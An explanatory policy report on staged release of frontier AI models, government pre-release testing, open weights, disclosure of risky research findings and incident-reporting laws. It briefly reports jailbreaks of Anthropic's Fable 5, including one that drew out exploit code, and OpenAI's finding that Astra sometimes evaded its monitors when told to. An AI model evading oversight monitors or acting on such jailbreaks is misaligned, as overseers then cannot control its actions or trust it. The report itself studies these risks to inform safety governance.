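Partners like these tell a developer little about misuse, because they are among the people least likely to attack anyone. They may also hesitate to publish results that embarrass the developer, for fear of losing early access. Bommasani and colleagues suggested in 2021 that a neutral "staged release board" should choose who gets a model early, partly to remove this fear, but Anthropic itself chose the partners for Project Glasswing.

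### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had made general release depend on better safeguards, and in April it planned to try them first on a less dangerous model. On 2 June it wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had strong enough safeguards. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 publicly and described the model's safeguards as robust enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly access had expanded from a handful of organisations to everyone. The last test results may have arrived that week, but neither announcement had specified what result would be good enough, so outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards met a fixed standard.

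Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers that detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers it instead, and the user is told. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions in early data. A student whose harmless biology question is flagged still gets a competent answer, so false alarms do less harm and Anthropic can make the classifiers more cautious.

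Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, without the hacking safeguards, to its Glasswing partners. It planned a third version for selected biologists, with the biology safeguards off and the hacking ones on.

Anthropic based its decision on the wider release on how well the safeguards withstood attempts to break them. Outsiders competing for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' conversations with these models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests, which leaves those customers with somewhat less privacy.

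Anthropic later made access to the less restricted versions more systematic. In October it began letting security teams apply for three levels of access to hacking functions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, as of November vetted defenders and life scientists can use Mythos 5.2, and everyone else can use Fable 5.2, the same model with safeguards.

### Astra

OpenAI gave Astra its highest risk rating for hacking and released the model on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme would get it first, and that paying users and developers would follow "in the coming days". Through Daybreak, verified defenders in companies and government can use AI for authorised security work.

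OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra's functions more slowly than it expanded access to users. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that Astra would help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code, but would not build attacks. OpenAI opened advanced security work first to a small group of testers, with members of a tier called Daybreak Blue to follow. It applied stricter refusals to accounts that seemed risky.

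OpenAI based the general release on its conclusion that its safeguards were sufficient. For the advanced functions, it named the next group of users but did not specify a test result or date for giving them access. A gap of a few days is also too short to learn much from the first users. The delay still annoyed other users, and TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that chief executive Sam Altman apologised for the staggered rollout.

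OpenAI extended its internal monitoring to all outside use in which Astra operates tools. If the monitor detects signs that the model is exceeding its authority, it can pause the task and ask the user to review the next action. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. A first month without detected problems would therefore be somewhat weaker evidence of safety than it was for earlier models.

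### Government access before release

The US government can now get access to a model before even the trusted partners do. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported agreements between the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers also give testers versions with weaker safeguards so they can see what the model itself can do.

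President Trump's executive order of 2 June, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called for a more formal arrangement:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
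3. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise a licensing requirement. Lawfare reported that an earlier draft had set the period at 90 days, and that some critics feared a voluntary review would become a licensing requirement. The order's definition is based only on hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that was dangerous only in biology. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements.

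Officials finalised the details of the White House's testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that they were still unpublished. A developer outside the process therefore can't easily find out what standard its model would have to meet.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after signing the order, the administration used a much blunter power to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The ban came on Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch. Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

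Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the decision to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Several found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit.

The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June the government let some trusted US organisations resume using Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

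Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt almost all new releases. In *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Transformer called the result an arbitrary form of licensing after the fact and suspected that the administration's feud with Anthropic had played a part. Most of the technical details come from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the jailbreak look minor. But comparing Fable 5 with models already on the market was the right test, because a recall does little good if people can get the same help elsewhere.

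Besides restricting Anthropic, the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the federal framework is voluntary in name only. After June, a developer that declined to take part could reasonably expect trouble.

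### How clinical trials stage a drug

Drug companies have introduced their products in stages for much longer than AI developers have. In phase 1 of a clinical trial, between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug while researchers look for a safe dose. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it so that researchers can learn whether it seems to work. Phase 3 usually involves 300 to 3,000 patients and compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. If regulators approve the drug, researchers monitor patients in ordinary use in phase 4, when rarer side effects may appear.

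The pace within a phase matters too. In London in 2006, researchers gave an experimental antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men about ten minutes apart. All six became critically ill within hours. European guidance now advises researchers to treat one volunteer first and wait before treating the next. An AI developer that releases a new function to 50,000 people in one morning takes a similar risk, although it can switch the function off.

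Each phase of clinical testing has its own question and a plan for answering it. Many large trials also have an independent committee that sees the results as they arrive and can recommend stopping. AI developers often ask the same vague question at every stage of a release, whether anything has gone wrong so far, and answer it themselves. They seldom have a comparison group, so if some early users develop delusions, nobody knows how many would have developed them anyway.

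Two other differences between staged release and drug trials are harder to remove. Patients in a phase 3 trial roughly resemble the people who will take the drug, but the trusted partners who test a hacking model are very different from the criminals who may use it later. A drug also stays the same between phases, while a developer may change its model or classifiers every few weeks, so evidence from an early stage may concern a version that has since been replaced.

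### What a clean trial can rule out

Suppose that 3,000 people use a model and none of them suffers or causes a severe event. If each user independently has a probability *p* of such an event, the chance of seeing none among *n* users is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, the solution is close to *p* = 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. With 3,000 users, the bound is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000.

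| Users without a severe event | 95% upper bound | Events this allows among 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 |

A developer that goes straight from 3,000 users to 100 million cannot use the clean trial to rule out 100,000 severe events, though the true number may well be zero. If it goes from *n* users to *k* times as many, the upper bound for the next stage is 3/*n* × *kn* = 3*k* events. That is 30 events for a tenfold increase and 6 for a doubling, whatever the value of *n*.

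The calculation assumes that the developer notices every event. If it notices only half of them, the bound doubles to 1 in 500. The bound also applies only to a period as long as the trial, so two weeks without an event is weak evidence about a year of use.

The bound doesn't hold for deliberate misuse, because attackers don't behave like random users with a fixed probability of causing harm. They keep trying until something works and then share the method, so one success can lead to thousands. They can also wait for the general release. If one person in 100,000 wants to use a model for a serious attack, a random sample of 3,000 people has about a 3% chance of including one, and the chance is probably lower for a vetted group. A general release to 100 million people would reach about 1,000 such people.

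A change in the user population has the same effect, even when no user is malicious. If the first 3,000 users are software engineers, the developer learns almost nothing from the trial about lonely teenagers or people in a mental health crisis. The bound applies to people like those in the trial, so a developer can extend it to the next group only by admitting users who resemble that group.

Attack tests fill some of this gap, but they have a similar limit. If skilled testers find no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours, and each hour has an equal chance of success, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3 per 1,000 hours. At that rate, a hundred equally skilled attackers working 40-hour weeks could find about 12 jailbreaks in the first week, after 4,000 hours of work. Developers therefore need to be able to detect and fix jailbreaks after release.

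### A sample gate

The gate below is for a hypothetical company that wants to open a coding assistant to ten times as many people. A severe event here means a serious injury or a computer break-in that investigators confirm the model helped cause.

| Part of the gate | What the company writes down |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to go from 30,000 users to 300,000. The hacking functions stay off. |
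| Entry conditions | The first 30,000 people have used the current version for 28 days without a severe event. Outside testers have attacked it for 1,000 hours, and engineers have fixed and retested every serious jailbreak. In a drill, staff have cut off one group of users, and then everyone, within 30 minutes. |
| New users | The company chooses two-thirds of them. An outside panel chooses the rest and includes people who have never used such a tool. |
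| Monitoring period | 28 days after the last new user joins. Staff investigate every serious alert and also read a random sample of conversations, with names removed. |
| Stopping rule | After one suspected severe event, the engineer on duty switches off the function involved within an hour, without asking permission. After two confirmed events, access goes back to the first 30,000 users. |
| Decision-maker | The head of safety, by name, with a named deputy. The head of product can't overrule them. The board can, but must give its reasons in writing. |
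| Starting again | A new model, a new tool or a weaker safeguard restarts the 28 days. |

If a month with 30,000 users passes without a severe event, the rule of three still allows for up to 30 such events among the next 300,000 users. The head of safety should state in writing whether that number would be acceptable. If it would not be, the company needs to expand to fewer users or get better evidence first.

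The company should set the stopping rule before the stage begins, because after a launch it is easy to find reasons not to count an incident. Anyone on duty should be able to stop the function, but only the head of safety should be able to restart it. The drill includes cutting off a single group of users because in June Anthropic had to cut off Americans as well as foreigners when it couldn't tell them apart.

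The main objection to such a gate is the delay. Going from 3,000 users to 100 million, growing at most tenfold at each step, takes five decisions. With 28 days before each, that adds up to about 20 weeks. Anthropic took nine weeks to go from Mythos Preview to Fable 5. A company with a competitor close behind will want to shorten the later stages, which give the best evidence about rare harms. It could save time more safely by running the attack tests during the monitoring period.

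### Open weights

Publishing a model's weights is the last stage a developer controls, because the developer can't recall or patch copies of the weights. The Partnership on AI points out that the developer also can't decommission systems others have built from those copies.

Evidence from a hosted service is also a poor basis for deciding to publish a model's weights. Much of a hosted model's protection comes from classifiers and monitoring on the developer's servers, which are not included with the weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can also retrain the model, which was easy even with GPT-2. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained copies of GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that the model learned the nuances of each ideology fairly quickly.

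The case for openness is still strong for many models. Solaiman argues that closed release concentrates power in a few rich companies, mostly in Western countries, which then decide what the rest of the world may do with the technology. Outsiders can examine a downloadable model far more thoroughly than one behind an API, and they can adapt it to needs its developer would never find profitable to serve. Bommasani and colleagues note that the open release of the language model BERT and its multilingual version may help speakers of languages that have too little text to train their own model. Open weights also protect users from losing a tool overnight, as Fable 5's users did in June. A hospital that had built a service on its own copy of a model could have kept the service running.

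These benefits don't require every model to be open, and the risk depends heavily on what the model can do. Publishing the weights of a model that writes music endangers few people, but publishing those of a model like Mythos Preview would have given attackers the same abilities as defenders before the defenders had patched anything.

Developers can stage a release only before the model is available to download. They can first host the model, publish a smaller version, or give defenders time to prepare. The Partnership recommends that testers also try to remove the safeguards by retraining the model before an open release. The reviewer should then compare the resulting model with what people can already download, and approve publication only if the difference would be acceptable no matter who used the model.

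## Deciding whether to publish a risky finding

Researchers can spread a dangerous ability without releasing a model, by explaining how to get it. A company might keep its own model on its servers but publish a paper on how to strip the safeguards from other developers' models. Publishing a finding therefore needs a separate decision from releasing a model, and like publishing weights, it cannot be undone.

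A team can often publish its result, method or dataset and hold back the rest. Learning from the result that something is possible may be enough to make others try it. The method saves them the work of finding out how, and the dataset lets them train their own model.

### The options

- **Publish in full.** Anyone can check the work, build on it or misuse it.
- **Delay.** The team publishes everything, but only after defenders have had time to prepare. Software security researchers commonly give a product's maker 90 days.
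- **Redact.** The team publishes its conclusions without the details someone would need to repeat the work.
- **Share with those who can repair the weakness.** The details go only to the product's maker, a government agency or another defender.
- **Withhold.** Nobody outside the team learns of the finding.

Readers of a redacted paper normally have to take the missing part on trust. In March 2026, Google's quantum computing team partly avoided this problem in a paper on how a future quantum computer could break the type of cryptography that protects Bitcoin. The cryptography firm Symbolic Software (2026) explains that the team withheld the circuit, the sequence of operations such a computer would carry out. The team instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets readers verify a claim without learning the secret behind it. The proof showed that the team had a circuit of the stated size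 that gave correct answers on 9,024 test inputs.

Other researchers had already worked out the hidden method by early June, according to EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google's Hidden Shor Optimization*. The published proof may have helped them, because it showed that a better circuit existed and how big it was.

### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 and 2012, biologists had their best-known argument about whether to publish risky findings. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people, but more than half of those known to have caught it had died. Fouchier's team sent its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*. The US government, which had funded both projects, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity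 to review the papers before publication.

In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions and leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It had never asked for this before. The board could only advise, but the journals held off publishing. In January, 39 flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, and the pause ended up lasting a year.

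The plan depended on giving the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them. Nobody had a system for choosing those people or stopping them from passing the papers on, and US rules on exports and public records made it harder to build one. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting concluded that publishing the full papers after a delay would be better than publishing redacted ones.

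On 30 March the board reversed its recommendation, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The researchers had explained their results more fully, and the altered virus looked less dangerous to ferrets than many had feared. The board also heard that the findings could help health officials recognise worrying changes in wild viruses, and it judged that the revised papers would not immediately help anyone cause harm. The government had issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern the day before, so the board could expect funders to catch such projects earlier. Michael Osterholm, a board member, complained afterwards that the organisers had slanted the meeting towards publication. Both papers came out in full by the end of June.

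The board had different papers and more information the second time, so its reversal doesn't prove that the first recommendation was wrong. The larger problem was that the board became involved so late. By the autumn of 2011 the viruses already existed, Fouchier had described the work at a conference in Malta, and an unknown number of people had seen drafts, so the board could only make the experiments harder to repeat. Before the work began, reviewers could have asked for a safer version of the experiment or settled who would receive the details, though they might still have approved everything.

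### What AI conferences tried

AI has no counterpart to the biosecurity board, so conferences have done most of the review of papers for wider harm. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to describe the broader impact of their work, both good and bad. Researchers with very theoretical papers could write that this did not apply to them. Reviewers could flag ethical concerns, but the conference would not reject a paper solely because of its statement.

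Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) report in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that the NeurIPS 2020 organisers sent 13 papers to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the broader impact statement or removed problematic datasets. The review therefore affected some decisions, but it covered very few of the more than 9,000 submissions, because only flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to the advisers.

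Ashurst and other researchers later examined the impact statements and found their quality "spotty at best", in the words of Deng and colleagues. An earlier experiment suggests one reason. A British research funder asked nanoscience applicants to list any environmental, health or social risks of their projects. Most listed minor risks such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. Prunkl and colleagues note that the applicants felt "out of their depth", and that those who went further had involved specialists from other fields. A machine-learning researcher who writes an impact statement alone just before the deadline will probably do no better than most of those applicants.

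NeurIPS relaxed the requirement in 2021 and moved the question about negative impacts into a longer checklist on responsible research. By 2025 the checklist also covered safeguards for any data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors could answer "no" and explain why, but the conference rejected papers without a checklist. Ethics reviewers commented on papers that other reviewers had flagged. ICML, another large conference, has required an impact statement since 2024, but its template includes a stock sentence for authors who think nothing needs highlighting. This saves mathematicians unnecessary work, but researchers can also use the sentence in a risky paper.

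Conferences share the biosecurity board's problem, because they see a project only when it is finished. In 2015 the networking conference SIGCOMM received a study of internet censorship that had used thousands of people's web browsers, without telling them, to test which sites were blocked. After long debates, the committee published the paper with a statement at the top about the ethical objections. Rejecting the paper would not have undone the experiment. In AI, rejection may not even keep a method from spreading, since many authors put their papers online before review.

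In May 2021, the Partnership on AI recommended that researchers consider the consequences of their work early on and disclose the risks when they publish. It also wanted research leaders to praise staff who identified possible harms, and conferences to review high-risk papers separately. The advice about praise matters because a researcher who reports a danger in their own work risks losing a publication and normally gets nothing in return.

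### Anthropic's lattice papers

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, which protects data with mathematical problems that should be very hard to solve even with a quantum computer. Two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on it. The main paper describes a faster quantum attack on some of the underlying problems. The other papers increased confidence in a less efficient type of lattice cryptography that lacks the structure the attack exploits.

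The same day, a new panel of 21 cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), published its own assessment. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the attack was far slower against the two standards than previously known attacks. CIRG's members serve in a personal capacity and advise on how to disclose a break, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026).

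An attack can be a major theoretical advance and still be useless in practice. For a simple version of the problem, the new attack's running time grows roughly as *n*^(log *n*), where *n* is the size of each component of the lattice. Cryptographers had expected much faster growth, more like 2^*n*. Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would multiply the attacker's work by 2^17, or about 130,000, if the running time were exactly *n*^(log₂ *n*), and by 2^256 if it were exactly 2^*n*.

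Those formulas leave out large factors that dominate at the sizes used in real systems. CIRG estimated that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the standards. The standards also keep *n* at 256 and add components to increase strength, so an attack that scales well with *n* has little advantage against them. The group expected others to improve the attack soon but did not know whether the improvements would ever matter in practice. It advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards and to design their systems so they could replace a broken scheme quickly.

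NIST (2026), the US standards agency, announced on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its standards for resisting quantum computers. It also urged organisations to adopt them faster. The announcement was useful reassurance, but NIST gave no technical reasons, so readers had to rely on CIRG's assessment and the papers to check the conclusion.

### Two weeks of rumours

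Anthropic had shared the results with several of the group's members on 16 November and had also given drafts to the US government. Outsiders heard that something was coming but not what it was. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, describes a *Nature* story of 26 November that speculated about a devastating breakthrough. Three days later, an Anthropic engineer posted a link to CIRG's new website, which promised a statement, and the post had more than 1.9 million views by midday. Elon Musk wrote that he had heard a leading lab had broken 2048-bit RSA, which protects online banking. According to Metz, in *AI has not cracked encryption yet, but it is getting closer*, Anthropic's share price rose 15% amid the rumours.

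Critics blamed the secrecy. Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, argued in The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption* that because the result threatened nobody, there was "little reason to keep it secret for so long". The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had received an advance copy, reassured cryptocurrency owners on his own initiative. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that he then asked why Anthropic had left this to "random folks like me". Knodel put more of the blame on commentators who would not wait.

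Two weeks is a short time to check four difficult papers, and publishing a mistaken claim about encryption could have caused a worse panic. But Anthropic could have kept the papers private and still announced early that they did not threaten systems in use. Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote much the same on the Friday before publication, but he didn't speak for the company.

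One good argument against such announcements is that if a company always reassures people about harmless findings, its silence will reveal when it has a dangerous one. A standing review group reduces this problem once people are used to it, because news that the group is meeting no longer suggests an emergency. CIRG, however, was so new that its website became a source of rumours.

### The HAWK disclosure in July

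Anthropic had an easier case in July, after its Claude Mythos Preview model found a much faster attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard on digital signatures. The attack cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies to government and industry. On 28 July it published the full method with working code and notified NIST's public mailing list at the same time. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

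Publishing in full was clearly right. Nobody was using HAWK, so the code endangered no one, and NIST holds an open competition so that people can find such flaws before a scheme becomes a standard. HAWK's designers, who were the people most likely to notice a mistake in the attack, also had a month or more to check it.

A longer delay in publishing would have achieved little. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), another team using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 independently attacked HAWK by a different mathematical route. Anthropic's attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, which many other organisations could afford.

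Checking a finding can take much longer than making it. The same model spent about a week developing an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher. Two Anthropic researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, then needed nearly a month to become confident that it worked. If a team shares a finding with no one, only its own staff can catch the errors, so even a finding kept from the public should go to a few outside specialists.

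### Discoveries that remain secret

There were other cryptographic discoveries that autumn besides the lattice papers. On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" and did not name the systems affected. The next day, a British official confirmed a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in use but also withheld the specifics, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

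A method for breaking a widely used encryption algorithm is the hardest kind of case. A company can patch a software bug within days, but replacing an encryption algorithm means changing browsers, bank cards, satellites and factory equipment. Britain's schedule for moving to quantum-resistant encryption runs until 2035. Researchers who publish immediately may give attackers years to use the method, but waiting until everyone has switched means keeping it secret for years while other people's models get better at finding it.

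Soghoian (2026) objects in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the experts who know the details are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy, so the public has to piece the story together from fragments. A bank's security team needs to know which of its systems to replace first, but it doesn't need the attack itself. The National Security Agency gave some of this guidance when it published a list of encryption methods that operators of classified and military networks should find and remove. Such a warning gives attackers a hint about where to look, but it lets defenders start work.

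Another response is to stop looking for risky findings. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had told staff to stop using the company's models to attack encryption, because a major breakthrough could "melt the internet". This spares the company from deciding whether to publish, but someone else could still find any weakness. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT cryptographer and CIRG member, said that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack cryptography, since nothing else would make it more trustworthy.

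Failed attacks are worth publishing too. CIRG asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems withstood the attacks and how much effort they spent. Chris Peikert, another member, argues in Coin Insider's *CIRG Launch Sparks AI Cryptography Speculation* that without this information, organisations may abandon sound schemes.

### Restricting biological data

A biology dataset can be hazardous even if no single entry is. Thousands of measurements of how changes to a virus affect its spread could train a model to predict which new changes would make it spread better. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026) proposed "biosecurity data levels", modelled on biosafety levels. Most biological data would stay open, and the strictest controls would apply to a small amount of new data that links a dangerous pathogen's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. Scientists already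 apply to committees for access to many collections of human genomes, so controlled access is workable, though it slows research and favours well-connected laboratories.

The evidence on whether leaving out training data makes models safer is mixed. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept their other abilities. They also withstood up to 300 million tokens of further training on the missing material, much more than models protected by other methods. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, so filtering gives less protection when a model can search the web.

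Filtering protected less well in a model trained on genomes. The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight model released in 2025, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black and colleagues (2025) trained it further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect people. The model then got better at predicting the sequences of other such viruses. It also gained some ability to recognise variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity, scoring 0.6, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. That is too weak to help an attacker much, but the experiment shows that training on publicly available data can partly undo the filtering.

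Restrictions therefore make the most sense for unpublished data. A funder can set the terms of access before the experiment, when the researchers can still plan around them. Nobody has tested whether such controls would stop a determined group from producing similar data itself.

### How to choose

Keeping a finding secret becomes riskier over time, partly because others may discover it. Suppose that five other groups each have a 1% chance per month of discovering a weakness. The chance that at least one has found it within a year is 1 − 0.99^60, or about 45%. If each group's monthly chance is 5%, the chance is about 95%. Nobody knows the true rate for a particular finding, but cheaper and more capable models raise it. A team should assume that secrecy only delays discovery, and decide what defenders will do in the meantime.

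The other main considerations are how much the details would add to what an attacker already has, and whether defenders need the details or only a warning. In the H5N1 dispute, health officials could use the details, which was an argument for publishing them. A bank replacing its encryption usually needs only the warning.

| Situation | Sensible default |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses the affected system, or the attack is far from practical | Get an outside check, then publish in full, as with HAWK and the lattice papers |
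| Defenders can repair the weakness within weeks or months | Give them the details and set a publication date |
| The repair will take years | Publish a warning and the remedy, hold back the method, and reconsider every few months |
| Nobody can repair the weakness, and the details would greatly help an attacker | Withhold the method, and let a few cleared specialists check it |
| The work has not started, and a likely result would be too dangerous to publish | Change the project or don't start it |

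A team should also decide sooner if the finding has leaked or attackers are already using it, because secrecy then mostly keeps the information from defenders.

The people who made the discovery shouldn't decide alone whether to publish it. They may want credit for a famous result, and their employer may want publicity or want to hide a weakness in its product. At least one person who gains nothing from either choice should see the full finding and record the reasons for the decision and a date for reviewing it. Anyone who receives an advance copy should agree not to trade on it, since a rumour has already affected Anthropic's shares.

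## Auditing and incident reporting after approval

Plans can change after reviewers approve them. A drug company might raise a dose, a laboratory might switch to another strain of virus, or an AI developer might connect its model to a new tool. Accidents also reveal dangers that the application didn't mention. In medicine and biology, researchers have to report both changes and accidents to the people who approved the work. AI developers now have to report some accidents to governments, but in the United States they rarely need anyone's permission to continue.

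### Following up studies on people

A researcher who wants to change an approved study sends the IRB an amendment and waits for approval, unless subjects need the change immediately for their safety. One experienced IRB member can usually approve a minor change, such as an extra survey question.

The IRB also re-examines riskier studies at least once a year, which is called continuing review. Until 2019, nearly all non-exempt studies required it. The revised Common Rule dropped the requirement for most studies that qualify for expedited review, and for those with only data analysis left, because the yearly paperwork did little to protect participants.

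Between reviews, researchers must promptly report any "unanticipated problem". The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which oversees the Common Rule, advises that a problem qualifies if it is unexpected, may be related to the research, and suggests that the study is riskier than anyone had recognised. The problem doesn't have to injure anyone. If a thief steals a laptop full of unencrypted psychiatric interviews, the researcher has to report the theft even if nobody reads the interviews.

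Drug trials have tighter deadlines, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can halt a trial. Its inspectors visit trial sites and compare the researchers' records with patients' files. OHRP mostly investigates after a complaint or a report of trouble.

Some institutions also seek voluntary accreditation. The main US accrediting body, AAHRPP, sends experts to examine an institution's whole system for protecting research subjects, including its IRB. They return after three years and then every five years. Accreditation impresses sponsors, but the federal rules apply with or without it.

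### Laboratory accidents

IBCs also review approved work periodically, and the NIH Guidelines require laboratories to report accidents. At biosafety level 2, staff must immediately report a spill that clearly exposes someone to an engineered organism. At levels 3 and 4 they must report possible exposures as well.

A separate federal programme covers laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as the Ebola virus. It applies to private companies too, because it doesn't depend on research funding. Inspectors normally visit before a laboratory can register or renew its registration, which lasts up to three years.

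| Event | Who hears first | Report to government | What the recipients can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected serious harm in a federally funded study | The IRB, within a week | OHRP and the funder, within a month of the IRB's hearing | The IRB can suspend the study; OHRP can restrict all such research at the institution |
| Serious, unexpected reaction in a drug trial | The company running the trial, immediately | The FDA, within 15 days, or 7 if the reaction is fatal or life-threatening | The FDA can halt the trial |
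| Exposure to an engineered organism at level 2 or above | The IBC, immediately | The NIH, immediately | The NIH can suspend funding or demand to approve the institution's future projects itself |
| Other significant accident or breach of the NIH Guidelines | The IBC | The NIH, within 30 days | The same |
| Theft, loss or release of a listed pathogen | The laboratory's responsible official | The federal programme, immediately | It can suspend or revoke the registration |

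Most of these reports go to someone who can stop the work. The deadlines for reporting to the IRB and OHRP come from guidance, while the rule itself requires only that reports be made "promptly".

### What AI developers must report

No US federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to the governor's statement in Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). California's SB 53 was the first state law to require such reports. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the law's "critical safety incidents", which include death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls.

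The law, as published by Counsel Stack, requires a frontier developer to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

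The law allows the office to pass reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but doesn't let it suspend a model. The reports are exempt from public records requests. The public will get only an annual summary with the developers' names removed, and the first is due on 1 January 2027. Secrecy may encourage developers to be frank, and it keeps details of unfixed weaknesses from attackers. But it also makes accidents harder for other developers to learn from.

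New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives New York's deadline for reporting incidents as 72 hours. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. The deadlines are set in the EU's code of practice, which developers may sign to help show that they comply with the Act.

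| Law or code | Applies from | Deadline for reporting an incident | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Not required | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Not required | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | See the Act | Every year, from 2028 | See the Act |
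| EU code of practice | AI Act duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | No annual audit, but outside evaluators must normally test the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act |

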